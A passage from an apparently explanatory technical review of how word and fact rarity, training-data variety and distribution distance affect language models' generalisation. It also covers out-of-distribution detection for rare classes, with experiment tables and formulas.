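| Meaning | The boat is sleeping on the mat | 31.9 points | 29.1 points |
| Word form | He couldn't sleeping last night | 19.9 points | 17.5 points |
| Agreement | The strategists analyzes | 12.6 points | 7.9 points |

Rarity did the most harm when the model needed to know something specific to the word. Agreement, which follows a pattern shared by thousands of other words, depended least on frequency. Models trained on the larger corpus also did better on words with the same small number of occurrences, which suggests that the rest of the text helped.

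Algayres and colleagues then placed one training sentence containing the tested word before each test sentence. This raised accuracy on meaning by about 5 points on average for words with one to seven occurrences, but lowered it for more common words. It also usually lowered scores on word form and agreement at every frequency. One likely reason is that the example adds little about a familiar word and makes the context less relevant. An average over all words could hide the benefit for rare ones.

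Rarity affects grammar much less in larger models. In *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation*, which introduced FreqBLiMP, White and Arase replaced words in a standard grammar test. For example, "Irene hired that man" became "Irene revitalized that procurator". Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.7% on the original sentences and 72.5% when the replacements were common words, probably in part because the new sentences were less plausible. When the replacements were very rare, it scored 70.8%, only about two points lower.

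This is consistent with the results from BERT, because a word that is rare in English can still appear many times in the training data of a model trained on trillions of words. Most of the rarest words in FreqBLiMP occur between 16 and 100 times per billion words. A trillion words of similar text would contain each of these words at least 16,000 times, which is more than the highest exposure that Wei and colleagues tested.

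Models can also handle words they have never seen better in some languages than in others. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) asked models for the plurals of invented nouns, made by changing the first consonant of real ones. The number of people who speak a language predicted accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did. Languages with more speakers usually have more text, so the models had probably seen more relatives of the invented words in those languages.

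### Rules and analogies

Psychologists have long debated how people handle new words. Someone who learns the invented verb "plip" will probably say "plipped" for the past tense. They may be following a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb, or they may be drawing an analogy with verbs they remember, such as "clip", "flip" and "skip". The two explanations agree about "plip" but differ on other cases:

| Explanation | A rare but regular word | A word unlike all known ones |
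|---|---|---|
| Rule | As easy as a common word, once the speaker knows it is a verb | Still regular, however strange it sounds |
| Analogy | Easy if similar words are regular, but less certain if some are exceptions | Harder as similarity falls, and possibly a complete failure |

The results for "a beautiful five days" fit both explanations. A model could compare the phrase with "a few days", or it could have learned a general rule that a quantity can count as a single unit.

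In *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns*, Prasada and Pinker (1993) tested the two explanations by varying how much invented verbs sounded like real ones. They compared 24 English speakers with Rumelhart and McClelland's small 1986 neural network, which generalises by similarity. The table shows how many verbs out of ten received a regular past tense.

| Type of verb | Example | People | Network |
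|---|---|---|---|
| Rhymes with many regular verbs | plip | 9.5 | 7 |
| Very different from known verbs | smaig | 9.2 | 4 |
| Breaks the usual sound patterns of English | ploamph | 8.9 | 1 |

The slight decline among people was not statistically significant. Irregular forms depended much more on similarity to known verbs. People gave an average of 5.9 irregular forms for ten verbs such as "spling", which resembles "fling" and "string", but 3.7 for ten less similar verbs such as "nist". Prasada and Pinker therefore proposed that people use a rule for regular verbs and analogy for irregular ones.

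Strange verbs sound odd in any tense, which could make their past tenses seem worse. In two experiments, people rated past tenses like "ploamphed" lower than ones like "plipped", but the gap was even larger for the plain verbs, "ploamph" and "plip". Forming the past tense therefore did not seem to add any difficulty. The network, however, failed to put the strange verbs in the past tense even though it could reproduce them unchanged.

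The network's failure is weak evidence against analogy in general, because the network had a very simple design and had trained on only 422 verbs. Prasada and Pinker also explain that handling regular verbs requires a coarse measure of similarity, under which any new verb resembles known ones. An analogy system with that measure would behave much like a rule. Whether "ploamph" is far from known verbs therefore depends on how the learner represents verbs.

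### Invented adjectives in a language model

*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) examines a similar question in GPT-J. English turns adjectives into nouns with "-ity", as in "availability", or "-ness", as in "selfishness". Adjectives ending in "-able" usually take "-ity" and those ending in "-ish" usually take "-ness", while those ending in "-ive" or "-ous" vary. The researchers invented 50 adjectives with each ending and checked that neither the adjectives nor their nouns appeared in GPT-J's training data.

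They also built a rule-based model and an analogy-based model from the real adjectives and nouns in that data. For a new adjective, the rule-based model applies the most reliable rule that fits. The analogy-based model compares it with all the stored adjectives and chooses the ending with the greatest total similarity. The table shows how often the best version of each model agreed with GPT-J.

| Ending | Invented example | Rule-based model | Analogy-based model |
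|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | friquish | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | cormasive | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | momogorous | 65.7% | 70.3% |

Both models made the same predictions for the regular endings, so those endings could not distinguish between the explanations. Analogy did slightly better on the variable endings, but the difference was statistically significant only for "-ous". For example, adjectives ending in "-lative" usually take "-ity", but GPT-J chose "-ness" for the invented adjective "pepulative", which closely resembles "manipulative". In the training data, "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times and "manipulativity" 26 times.

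Similarity thus helped to explain GPT-J's choices for new words, and frequency its confidence about words in its training data. GPT-J was more confident in the correct noun if that noun had occurred over 100 times than if it had occurred 10 times or fewer. This held even for the most regular endings, where a strict rule would apply equally to rare and common words. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J stores individual words and generalises from them by analogy.

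Their results rule out a strict version of the rule explanation, in which memory never stores regular forms. But Prasada and Pinker also describe a weaker version, in which memory may store some regular forms and the rule covers the rest, so common regular words can have an advantage. The experiment with BERT likewise found strong frequency effects in a model that seemed to have learned a rule.

The invented adjectives also don't test the other prediction. "Friquish" is new but has a familiar ending, so it has many close relatives and is more like "plip" than "ploamph". A stricter test would use words that share nothing with known ones except the property a rule depends on. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) proposes such a test for the choice between "a" and "an". It finds that models represent the relevant sound along a single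 direction in their token embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens. The test would be to invent tokens that differ only in that direction and see whether the model's choice changes.

Models may also generalise differently from people. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) found that models could learn an irregular pattern in Spanish verbs, but none extended it to invented verbs as native speakers did. Hofmann and colleagues tested their invented adjectives on 22 English speakers. An analogy-based model that counted each known word once matched people's choices best, while one that counted every occurrence matched GPT-J best. On the variable endings, GPT-4 matched people's choices even less than GPT-J did.

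Repetition seems to affect language models more than it affects people, who give more weight to the number of different words that follow a pattern. But variety also helps models. Those trained by Misra and Mahowald learned more from 1,224 varied examples than from the same number of repetitive ones.

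## Small models trained on invented data

Researchers who invent their training data can decide exactly how often a fact occurs and how closely a test question resembles the text that states it. Many experiments of this kind use biographies of fictional people. As *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) points out, the facts in such a biography don't follow from one another, so a model can't work out an answer it hasn't learned.

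### Repeating a fact and rewording it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. A program turned these facts into six-sentence biographies, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small language models from scratch on everyone's biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people, and then asked the same kinds of question about the other half.

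When each person had only one biography, the models learned to reproduce it but could rarely answer questions about it. Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) gives their average accuracy as 9.7%. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, accuracy was over 96.6%. Larger models, longer training and other fine-tuning settings did not solve the problem for people with a single biography.

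In ordinary text, facts that appear more often also tend to be worded in more ways, but this experiment separates the two. Training longer on one fixed biography repeated the facts without varying their wording, and it did not help the models answer questions.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states. When a model had trained on varied biographies of each person, the classifiers could read almost all of the person's facts from its representation of the name. When it had trained on a single biography per person, the information was spread over the name and the other words of the text. The model had encoded the facts but couldn't recall them when questioned, because a question contains the name but not the rest of the biography.

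The varied biographies contained no questions, so variety seems to have helped by changing how the model stored the facts rather than by putting a near-copy of the test question in the training data.

Text about other people can also make a person's facts easier for a model to recall. Giving only some people varied biographies significantly raised accuracy for the rest. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even when each person had only one biography.

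Larger models show a similar pattern. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on new facts. After training on repeated statements, the models often gave approximately correct answers, but their scores were 26 to 28 percentage points lower under a stricter standard. Training on varied recall questions and paraphrases helped them apply the facts in new ways, although it included no examples of such applications.

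But rewording doesn't always help. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), repeating the same text improved performance up to about 20 exposures, after which performance levelled off and then fell sharply. With paraphrases, performance kept rising until about 40 exposures in models with at least 7 billion parameters, but paraphrasing slightly harmed a model with 1 billion. The advantage of paraphrasing over repetition largely disappeared when each training step included more general text.

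### How much a model stores

In a later part of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much knowledge a model can store. A fact with D equally likely values takes log₂ D bits to record. Their invented people have 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, and the employer determines the city of work. One person's facts therefore take

log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 46.6 bits

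Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. If we ignore the bits needed for names, a model with 100 million parameters could store the facts for about 4.3 million people after 1,000 exposures and 2.1 million after 100. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a newer estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for similar models.

The 2-bit figure held across the data sets Allen-Zhu and Li tried, including one with a single fixed biography per person. So fixed wording barely affects how much a model can store, even though it can make the stored facts nearly useless for answering questions.

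The effect of a given number of exposures also depends on the rest of the data. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, models stored about 20 times less useful knowledge after 100 exposures than they did without the junk. Even after 1,000 exposures, they stored 1.3 times less than models trained without junk stored after 100. Starting each useful passage with a special marker reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

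*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted invented facts into natural text and trained models with 360 million parameters on it. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Learning looked much slower in Kandpal and colleagues' counts of real documents, possibly because many of those documents didn't state the fact.

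### Combining two facts

Knowing two facts doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, illustrate the task with "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", from which a model should infer that Barack's wife was born in 1964. They used meaningless tokens instead of real names, and built the data as follows:

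1. They created 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 relations to random other entities, which makes 40,000 single facts.
2. They assigned 5% of these facts, or 2,000, to a held-out group.
3. They combined the other 38,000 into derived facts, each of which follows from two single facts.
4. They trained a small transformer on all 40,000 single facts and on some of the derived facts.
5. They tested it on new derived facts, some from the 38,000 ordinary facts and some from the held-out group.

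The model therefore learned every held-out fact, but never saw one used in a derivation. The rule for deriving facts is

(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) ⟹ (h, r₁, r₂, t)

Here h is Barack, r₁ is "wife", b is Michelle, r₂ is "born in" and t is 1964. The model received h, r₁ and r₂ and had to give t immediately, without writing down b.

In the main experiment, the training data had about 274,000 derived facts, or 7.2 for every ordinary single fact. The model fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then its accuracy on new derived facts from the ordinary group had reached at most 9.2%. Training for about 50 times as long raised this to nearly 100%. Improvement long after a model has memorised its training data is called grokking. Accuracy on derived facts from the held-out group was still zero after 2 million steps.

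The model learned the rule faster when the ratio of derived to single facts was higher. At a ratio of 18, it reached 96.7% on new derived facts from the ordinary group before it had finished fitting the training data. Increasing the number of entities at the same ratio did not speed up learning in this way. The ratio is also the average number of derived facts that use a given ordinary fact as their first step, and the average number that use it as their second, so it measures how often the training data shows each fact in use.

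Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to how much the model has to store. At a ratio of 7.2, memorising everything requires storing about 314,000 facts. A model that derives its answers needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 in total. Training tends to favour the more compact solution, partly because of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. As the ratio rises, memorising requires more storage, while the storage needed to derive answers hardly changes.

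### Why composition failed and comparison worked

To see how the model combined facts, Wang and colleagues replaced parts of its internal state with those from a slightly different input and checked whether the output changed. They found that the lower layers retrieve the first fact, from Barack to Michelle, and the upper layers retrieve the second, from Michelle to 1964. The model can answer only if its upper layers hold a copy of the second fact, and training creates that copy only for facts that have been used as a second step. The held-out facts had never been used that way, so the lower layers found the right intermediate entity but the upper layers couldn't complete the answer.

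Another experiment tested comparison. The single facts gave the values of 20 attributes for 1,000 entities, and the derived facts stated which of two entities had the higher value, for example which was older. The researchers again held out 10% of the single facts from every derived fact used in training. This time the model learned to compare the held-out facts correctly. It retrieved both values in parallel in its lower layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact.

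The held-out facts were missing from the derived examples in both experiments, but only composition failed. This difference came from where the model had to use each fact, so counting exposures or comparing test questions with the training data would not have predicted it. A version of the model that shared parameters between layers did better on composition with held-out facts.

### Attempts to make held-out facts usable

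Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, used ordinary sentences for the experiment. They gave each of 100,000 invented people a friend and an enemy, and asked questions such as when a person's friend was born. Every person had five differently worded biographies, but only one group of people appeared in two-step training examples.

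With the best of nine training formats, a small GPT-2 model correctly answered 76% of two-step questions about people in that group, even though its fine-tuning had not covered them. For people outside the group, it correctly answered 82% of single-step questions but only 1% of two-step questions. Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can answer two-step questions about a person only after that person has appeared in two-step examples.

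An October 2026 experiment in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) shows that this isn't always necessary. Venuto and Venuto used a smaller version of the original symbolic task, with 200 entities. They presented each single fact a second time with a placeholder token, which moved the fact to the position of the second step in a two-step question. They added no derived facts from the held-out group.

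| Single facts also shown in the second-step position | Two-step examples from ordinary facts | Result on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Near zero |
| Ordinary and held-out | Yes | Complete success |
| Held-out only | Yes | Failure |
| All ordinary and some held-out | Yes | Partial success |
| Ordinary and held-out | No | Failure |

The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows. The held-out facts appeared in the same forms in both, but the model could combine them only when the ordinary facts also appeared in the second-step position. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format connects the held-out facts to the rule the model learns from ordinary ones. It is unclear whether this would work in natural text, where a fact has no fixed position. In a larger version of the task, showing only some of the held-out facts in the new position did not help.

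Large models have a similar weakness when they can't write out their reasoning. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with reasoning turned off. When the prompt supplied the facts, using invented names, the models correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three steps. When they had to recall the facts, they correctly answered 37 to 64% of two-step questions and at most 12% of those with four or more steps, although they could recall each fact separately.

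### Reasoning in written steps

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps, also works only close to the training data. They trained small models from scratch to transform strings of letters and write down each intermediate result. One operation shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet, turning "APPLE" into "NCCYR". The other moves the first letter to the end, turning "APPLE" into "PPLEA".

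| Pairs of operations in training | Pair in the test | Correct steps | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except two moves | Two moves | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except two shifts | Two shifts | 100% | 0.01% |
| A shift, then a move | A move, then a shift | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, both orders give the same final string. The model followed the order from its training, so it wrote the wrong intermediate step but reached the right answer. It got everything right on pairs of operations from the training data.

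Zhao and colleagues also varied length and format. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, often adding or removing letters to get back to four. Random changes to the prompt also lowered performance. Inserting an extra token lowered it most, and changing the letters or the names of the operations had a larger effect than changing the other words.

Fine-tuning easily repaired the failures. Models quickly learned the new transformation even when only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning examples showed it. That would be about 69 examples in a set of 456,976, the number of possible four-letter strings. This suggests that having a few examples of a transformation is very different from having none.

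There are several reasons not to apply these results directly to large models. Some of the tests were impossible to pass. A model trained only on letter shifts cannot learn what the name of the other operation means, so its score of zero doesn't measure its ability to reason. The tests with two familiar operations are fairer, but three combinations in the training data are little evidence for a general rule. Similarly, a training set of four-letter strings contains no evidence that length can vary. Large models learn from far more varied text, and variety helped in the experiments with biographies and removed constructions.

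Zhao and colleagues found similar trends after fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on their invented data. But these results show how models behave after narrow fine-tuning, which may itself make them less flexible. The researchers acknowledge that letter strings lack much of the complexity of language, and that they couldn't measure how far test questions are from the secret training data of commercial models. OpenAI's o1-preview had already performed almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones.

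The paper's mathematical argument does not settle the matter either. Its theorem states that, with probability 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + 2B × TV + B × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

B is the largest possible loss on one example, n is the number of training examples, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of examples. If the training distribution could not produce any of the test questions, TV is 1. The limit is then at least 2B, which is above the largest possible loss, so the theorem doesn't restrict the loss at all. Like diversity shift, TV doesn't measure how far the test questions are from the training data. If all the training strings have four letters, TV is 1 whether the test strings have five letters or a hundred.

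### Rare sentences with known probabilities

Researchers can also study rarity without any change of distribution. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million web sentences and treated the text it generated as an artificial language. They could calculate the exact probability of every sentence in this language. They then trained new models on a million of its sentences and tested them on 500,000 others from the same source, measuring

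error = ln(model's probability) − ln(true probability)

An error of −2 means the model assigns a sentence about a seventh of its true probability. The new models generally underestimated the probability of the test sentences, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. More training data reduced the error at first, but the improvement levelled off before 30 million training sentences.

Any imperfect model underestimates the log probability of sentences from the true source on average. This average error is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero for a perfect model and positive for any other. The finding that the error grew with rarity is more informative, but sentence length may explain part of the increase, because rare sentences tend to be longer and errors in log probability add up over a sentence.

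LeBrun and colleagues then made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. They plotted the model's error against each sentence's true probability and the number of edits. The model underestimated the probability of rare sentences that came directly from the language, but overestimated that of equally rare sentences with many edits. The direction of the error therefore depended on how far the sentence was from normal text. This experiment separates the effect of distance from that of rarity, although it measures probability estimates rather than correct answers.

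Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, examined how a model makes predictions in rare contexts. With few observations of a context, a sensible estimate also uses similar contexts:

estimate = w × rate in this context + (1 − w) × average rate in similar contexts

w = (n/σ²) / (n/σ² + 1/τ²)

Here n is the number of observations, σ² is the variance within the context and τ² is the variance between contexts. If both variances are 1, one observation gets a weight of 0.5 and nine get 0.9.

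Kapatsinski trained GPT-2 further on an invented language with 110 new context words, whose frequencies followed Zipf's law. The model's predictions were much like those of this formula. In rare contexts, they moved towards the average of related contexts, but less so when those contexts differed more from one another. The predictions were most accurate after 11 passes through the data. With further training, the model relied less on related contexts and became less accurate. Relying on related contexts can therefore improve predictions for a rare item that follows the same pattern, but it may pull predictions for a rare exception towards the wrong answer.

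### Experiments that come close to a full crossing

No experiment appears to have varied exposure and distance independently, at several levels each, and measured accuracy for every pairing of levels. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) describes two measures that such an experiment could use, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Atom divergence measures how much the frequencies of the parts differ between training and test, and compound divergence does the same for their combinations. Researchers can therefore keep the parts equally common while making their combinations less familiar.

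Zhou and colleagues tested one condition of such a design, using inputs that combined rare elements in new ways. They added handwritten characters to their digit task, each from a class that appeared exactly once in training, and tested networks on inputs that contained two of them. The network that processed each image separately again did well, but only if it had memorised the single examples. It did much worse when strong weight decay prevented memorisation.

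*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) comes closest to fully crossing rarity with distance. The researchers listed all the formulas in one variable with up to six operations, such as addition, multiplication and sine, and kept about 7 million. A small transformer received 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write a formula that fit them. The researchers measured the distance between two formulas by structure (how their operations fit together) and by behaviour (the shapes of their graphs).

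One experiment varied how often different kinds of formula appeared in the training data without changing which formulas could appear. The training formulas were sampled evenly by structure, evenly by behaviour, or for variety in both. The table shows the percentage of new formulas that the models got right on the first attempt.

| Training sample | Test: varied in both | Test: even by behaviour | Test: even by structure |
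|---|---|---|---|
| Varied in both | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Even by behaviour | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Even by structure | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

All the results in a column come from the same test formulas, so differences within a column can't come from the difficulty of the formulas. On the varied test, models trained on the sample that was even by behaviour were about half as accurate as models trained on the varied sample. So the frequency of each kind of formula in training had a large effect on accuracy, even though both samples were drawn from the same set of possible formulas.

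In the other experiment, Voigt and colleagues trained models on the 80% of formulas nearest the centre of the collection and tested them on the outer 20%. When they measured distance by behaviour, accuracy was 13.1% both inside and outside the training region. When they measured it by structure, accuracy fell from 18.8% inside to 13.0% outside. So the models could produce unfamiliar graphs from familiar structures, but had more trouble with unfamiliar structures. Larger models were more accurate both inside and outside the training region, but the gap for unfamiliar structures widened.

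This fall of about 31% is smaller than the halving in the first experiment, so a change in frequency can do more harm than a move outside the training region. But the outer formulas may simply be harder, since some were longer than any in training, and the researchers did not train a comparison model on them. They also ran the two experiments separately, without varying how often the formulas closest to the outer region appeared in training, so the results don't show whether more examples nearby make up for distance.

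## Telling a rare class from a foreign input

A classifier assigns one of its training classes to every input, even a foreign input, meaning one that belongs to none of those classes. An out-of-distribution detector identifies inputs that the classifier should not label. Ideally, it rejects foreign inputs but accepts an input from a class with only five training examples. The rare-class input has a large density ratio w, while a foreign input lies outside the support.

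### Three ways to score unfamiliarity

The simplest detectors use the classifier's own confidence. The network computes a number f_k(x), called a logit, for each class k, and converts the logits into probabilities:

confidence(x) = max over k of exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

Low confidence suggests a foreign input. But confidence depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 12, 10 and 10 give the same 79% as logits of 2, 0 and 0. The energy score also takes their overall size into account:

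energy(x) = −T × log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)/T)

With the constant T set to 1, the energies are −12.2 and −2.2. Higher energy suggests a foreign input, so the second input looks more foreign.

A detector can instead use a generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs without any labels. Some of these models predict each pixel x_d from the pixels before it, which gives the likelihood

log p(x) = Σ_d log p(x_d | x₁, …, x_(d−1))

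The third kind of score measures distance in the classifier's feature space. The features h(x) are the numbers that the network computes just before the logits. If class c has mean features μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

distance(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The covariance matrix adjusts for how much the class varies in each direction. A gap of 5 units adds 25 to the score in a direction where the class has a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 where the standard deviation is 10.

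Researchers often report two measures of a detector's performance. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random foreign input as more foreign than a random known one, so guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is a false-alarm rate, usually the share of known inputs that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of foreign ones.

### House numbers that look more likely than the training data

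Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that likelihood can fail badly as a detector. They trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured the likelihood of other images in bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

D is the number of values in an image, here 32 × 32 pixels × 3 colours = 3,072. A lower result means a higher likelihood.

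| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs used in training | 3.386 |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 2.389 |
| Images of a single colour | 0.589 |

The average scores of house numbers and new CIFAR-10 photographs differ by about 1.075 bits per dimension, or 3,300 bits per image, so the model gives an average-scoring house number about 2^3,300 times the density of an average-scoring photograph. Two other types of generative model made the same error, and averaging five Glow models didn't help. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers.

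Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by the spread of the pixel values. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them. For a single pixel and a Gaussian model with variance s², the difference in average log likelihood is

average for house numbers − average for photographs = (σ²_photographs − σ²_house numbers) / 2s²

This is positive whenever the house numbers have the smaller variance. They therefore lie in the dense middle of the distribution, much like the centre of the high-dimensional Gaussian discussed earlier. Making images greyer reduces their variance and, as the explanation predicts, raised their likelihood. The argument is only a rough approximation for Glow itself, and the detailed version covers a restricted form of the model.

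In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) offer a related explanation, that an image's background dominates its likelihood. They trained a model on Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing on a black background, and found a correlation of 0.85 between an image's likelihood and its share of black pixels. Images of handwritten digits have more black pixels, so the model gave them higher likelihoods than the clothes.

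To correct for this, they trained a second model on the same images after randomly changing some of the pixels, typically 10 to 20%. The changes destroy the shape of a shirt but leave the general statistics of the background. The detector then compares the two models:

ratio(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels. A low ratio suggests a foreign input.

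| Known inputs | Foreign inputs | AUROC with likelihood | AUROC with the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 8.9% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 9.5% | 93.0% |
| DNA of 10 known classes of bacteria | DNA of 60 classes discovered after 2016 | 62.6% | 75.5% |

The bacteria are a more realistic test because the foreign classes are of the same general kind as the known ones. Detection was easier for bacteria genetically farther from the known classes, with a correlation of 0.57 between genetic distance and AUROC.

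The ratio doesn't remove the effect of rarity. Among the clothing images, those with the lowest ratios had rare patterns, such as striped dresses and sandals with high ropes. All of them belonged to known classes, so a strict threshold would flag these unusual examples first.

The method also depends on the choice of background model. *Resultant* (2024) shows that the ratio improves on plain likelihood only if the background model gives foreign inputs a higher average log likelihood than known ones. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) interprets the background model as a stand-in for the unknown distribution of foreign inputs. The ratio should then work best on foreign inputs that resemble the stand-in. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that users still have to work out the background statistics of their data and train a model of them.

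### Why detectors flag rare classes

In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested how detectors perform when some classes are much rarer than others. They trained the same network on the balanced CIFAR-10 dataset and on a version in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. One of the best detectors used outlier exposure, which adds unlabelled foreign images to the training data and trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on them. Its false-alarm rate rose from 15% with balanced classes to 35% with unbalanced ones.

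Imbalance may not explain the whole increase, because the usual way of making the unbalanced version also cuts the training set from 50,000 images to about 12,400. But a plot of the network's features showed that the rare classes were the main problem. Foreign images overlapped heavily with rare classes such as horses and ships, and were well separated from common ones such as aeroplanes.

Each kind of score can confuse the two. A network that has seen few ships tends to be unsure about a new one, so its confidence is low, as it should be for a foreign image. Distance fails for other reasons, which Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, trace to two problems:

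- **Feature length:** The length of the feature vector depends on how common the class is. In the networks they plotted, it was 1.13 to 1.49 times as large for rare classes as for common ones, so distance partly measures class frequency.
- **Covariance:** Five images can show how a class varies in at most four directions, while a network may have hundreds of features. The estimated covariance matrix is then unreliable.

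Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025) note in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* that networks often make the opposite error and assign foreign images to common classes, because the training data biases them towards those classes.

### Training the network to separate the two

Wang and colleagues also tested on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The most common class has 500 training images and the rarest has 5, for a total of about 10,900. They call the rarer half of the classes, those with about 49 images or fewer each, the tail. The test set has the same number of images from every class, so w is about 22 for the rarest class and 0.2 for the most common one. The foreign test images come from six other collections, including ones of textures, house numbers and scenes.

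Their training objective has three parts:

total loss = L_known + 0.5 × L_foreign + 0.1 × L_tail

L_known rewards correct labels on known images. L_foreign comes from outlier exposure and rewards equal probabilities for all classes on foreign training images. L_tail applies only to tail images. For a tail image x, it is the average over the other images p of the same class of

−log [ exp(z(x)·z(p)/τ) / Σ_a exp(z(x)·z(a)/τ) ]

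Here z is a list of numbers derived from the features, and z(x)·z(p) measures the similarity of two images. The sum covers the other tail images and the foreign images, and τ is 0.1. Suppose a ship has a similarity of 0.8 to another ship. If the only other image in the sum is a foreign one with a similarity of 0.5, the loss is about 0.05. If the foreign image has a similarity of 0.9, the loss is about 1.3. Training therefore moves ships closer together and away from foreign images.

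L_tail leaves out common classes because they are already well separated from foreign images, and including them would make the network concentrate on that easier distinction. It also doesn't pull foreign images towards one another, because they have no class in common. Wang and colleagues then retrained a small part of the network on only known images. They used this version to name the class and the original to detect foreign images.

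Detection improved slightly, with an average false-alarm rate of 67.4%, compared with 68.9% for outlier exposure alone. The new method's rate ranged from 53% when the foreign images were house numbers to 80% when they were CIFAR-10 photographs, which look most like the known images. Accuracy on known images improved more, from 39.0% to 43.1%. In the breakdown by component, most of that gain came from the retraining step, not from L_tail.

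### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Feng and colleagues extended the approach by also pushing foreign images away from common classes. They adjusted τ for each class and chose the foreign training images based on whether they resembled common classes, rare classes or neither.

In *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025) used a network pretrained on ImageNet, linked each image to the ones with the most similar features, and combined information across the links. Linking alone hardly lowered the false-alarm rate, from 68.9% to 68.6%, and pretraining alone raised it to 71.2%, but the two together lowered it to 58.9%. Also adjusting the network to the statistics of the new images lowered it to 50.3%. A class with five images in CIFAR-100 may be less rare for a pretrained network, since ImageNet probably contains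 many similar objects.

Peng and colleagues left the network unchanged and corrected the distance score. They scaled all feature vectors to the same length and used one covariance matrix for all the classes. For a network with fairly simple training and no foreign images, the AUROC on unbalanced CIFAR-100 was:

| | Separate covariance for each class | Shared covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Original features | 50.4% | 54.8% |
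| Features scaled to the same length | 72.0% | 78.4% |

The original distance score was no better than guessing, although the network's features contained enough information to do much better. The energy score reached 73.4% on the same network.

The next table compares results on unbalanced CIFAR-100. Peng and colleagues combined their corrected distance with PATT, a 2025 training method for unbalanced classes.

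| Method | AUROC | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of an ordinary classifier | 61.0% | 82.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9% | 68.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 73.3% | 67.4% |
| Feng and colleagues | 76.1% | 62.9% |
| Udayangani and colleagues | 85.1% | 50.3% |
| Corrected distance, simple training | 78.4% | 56.9% |
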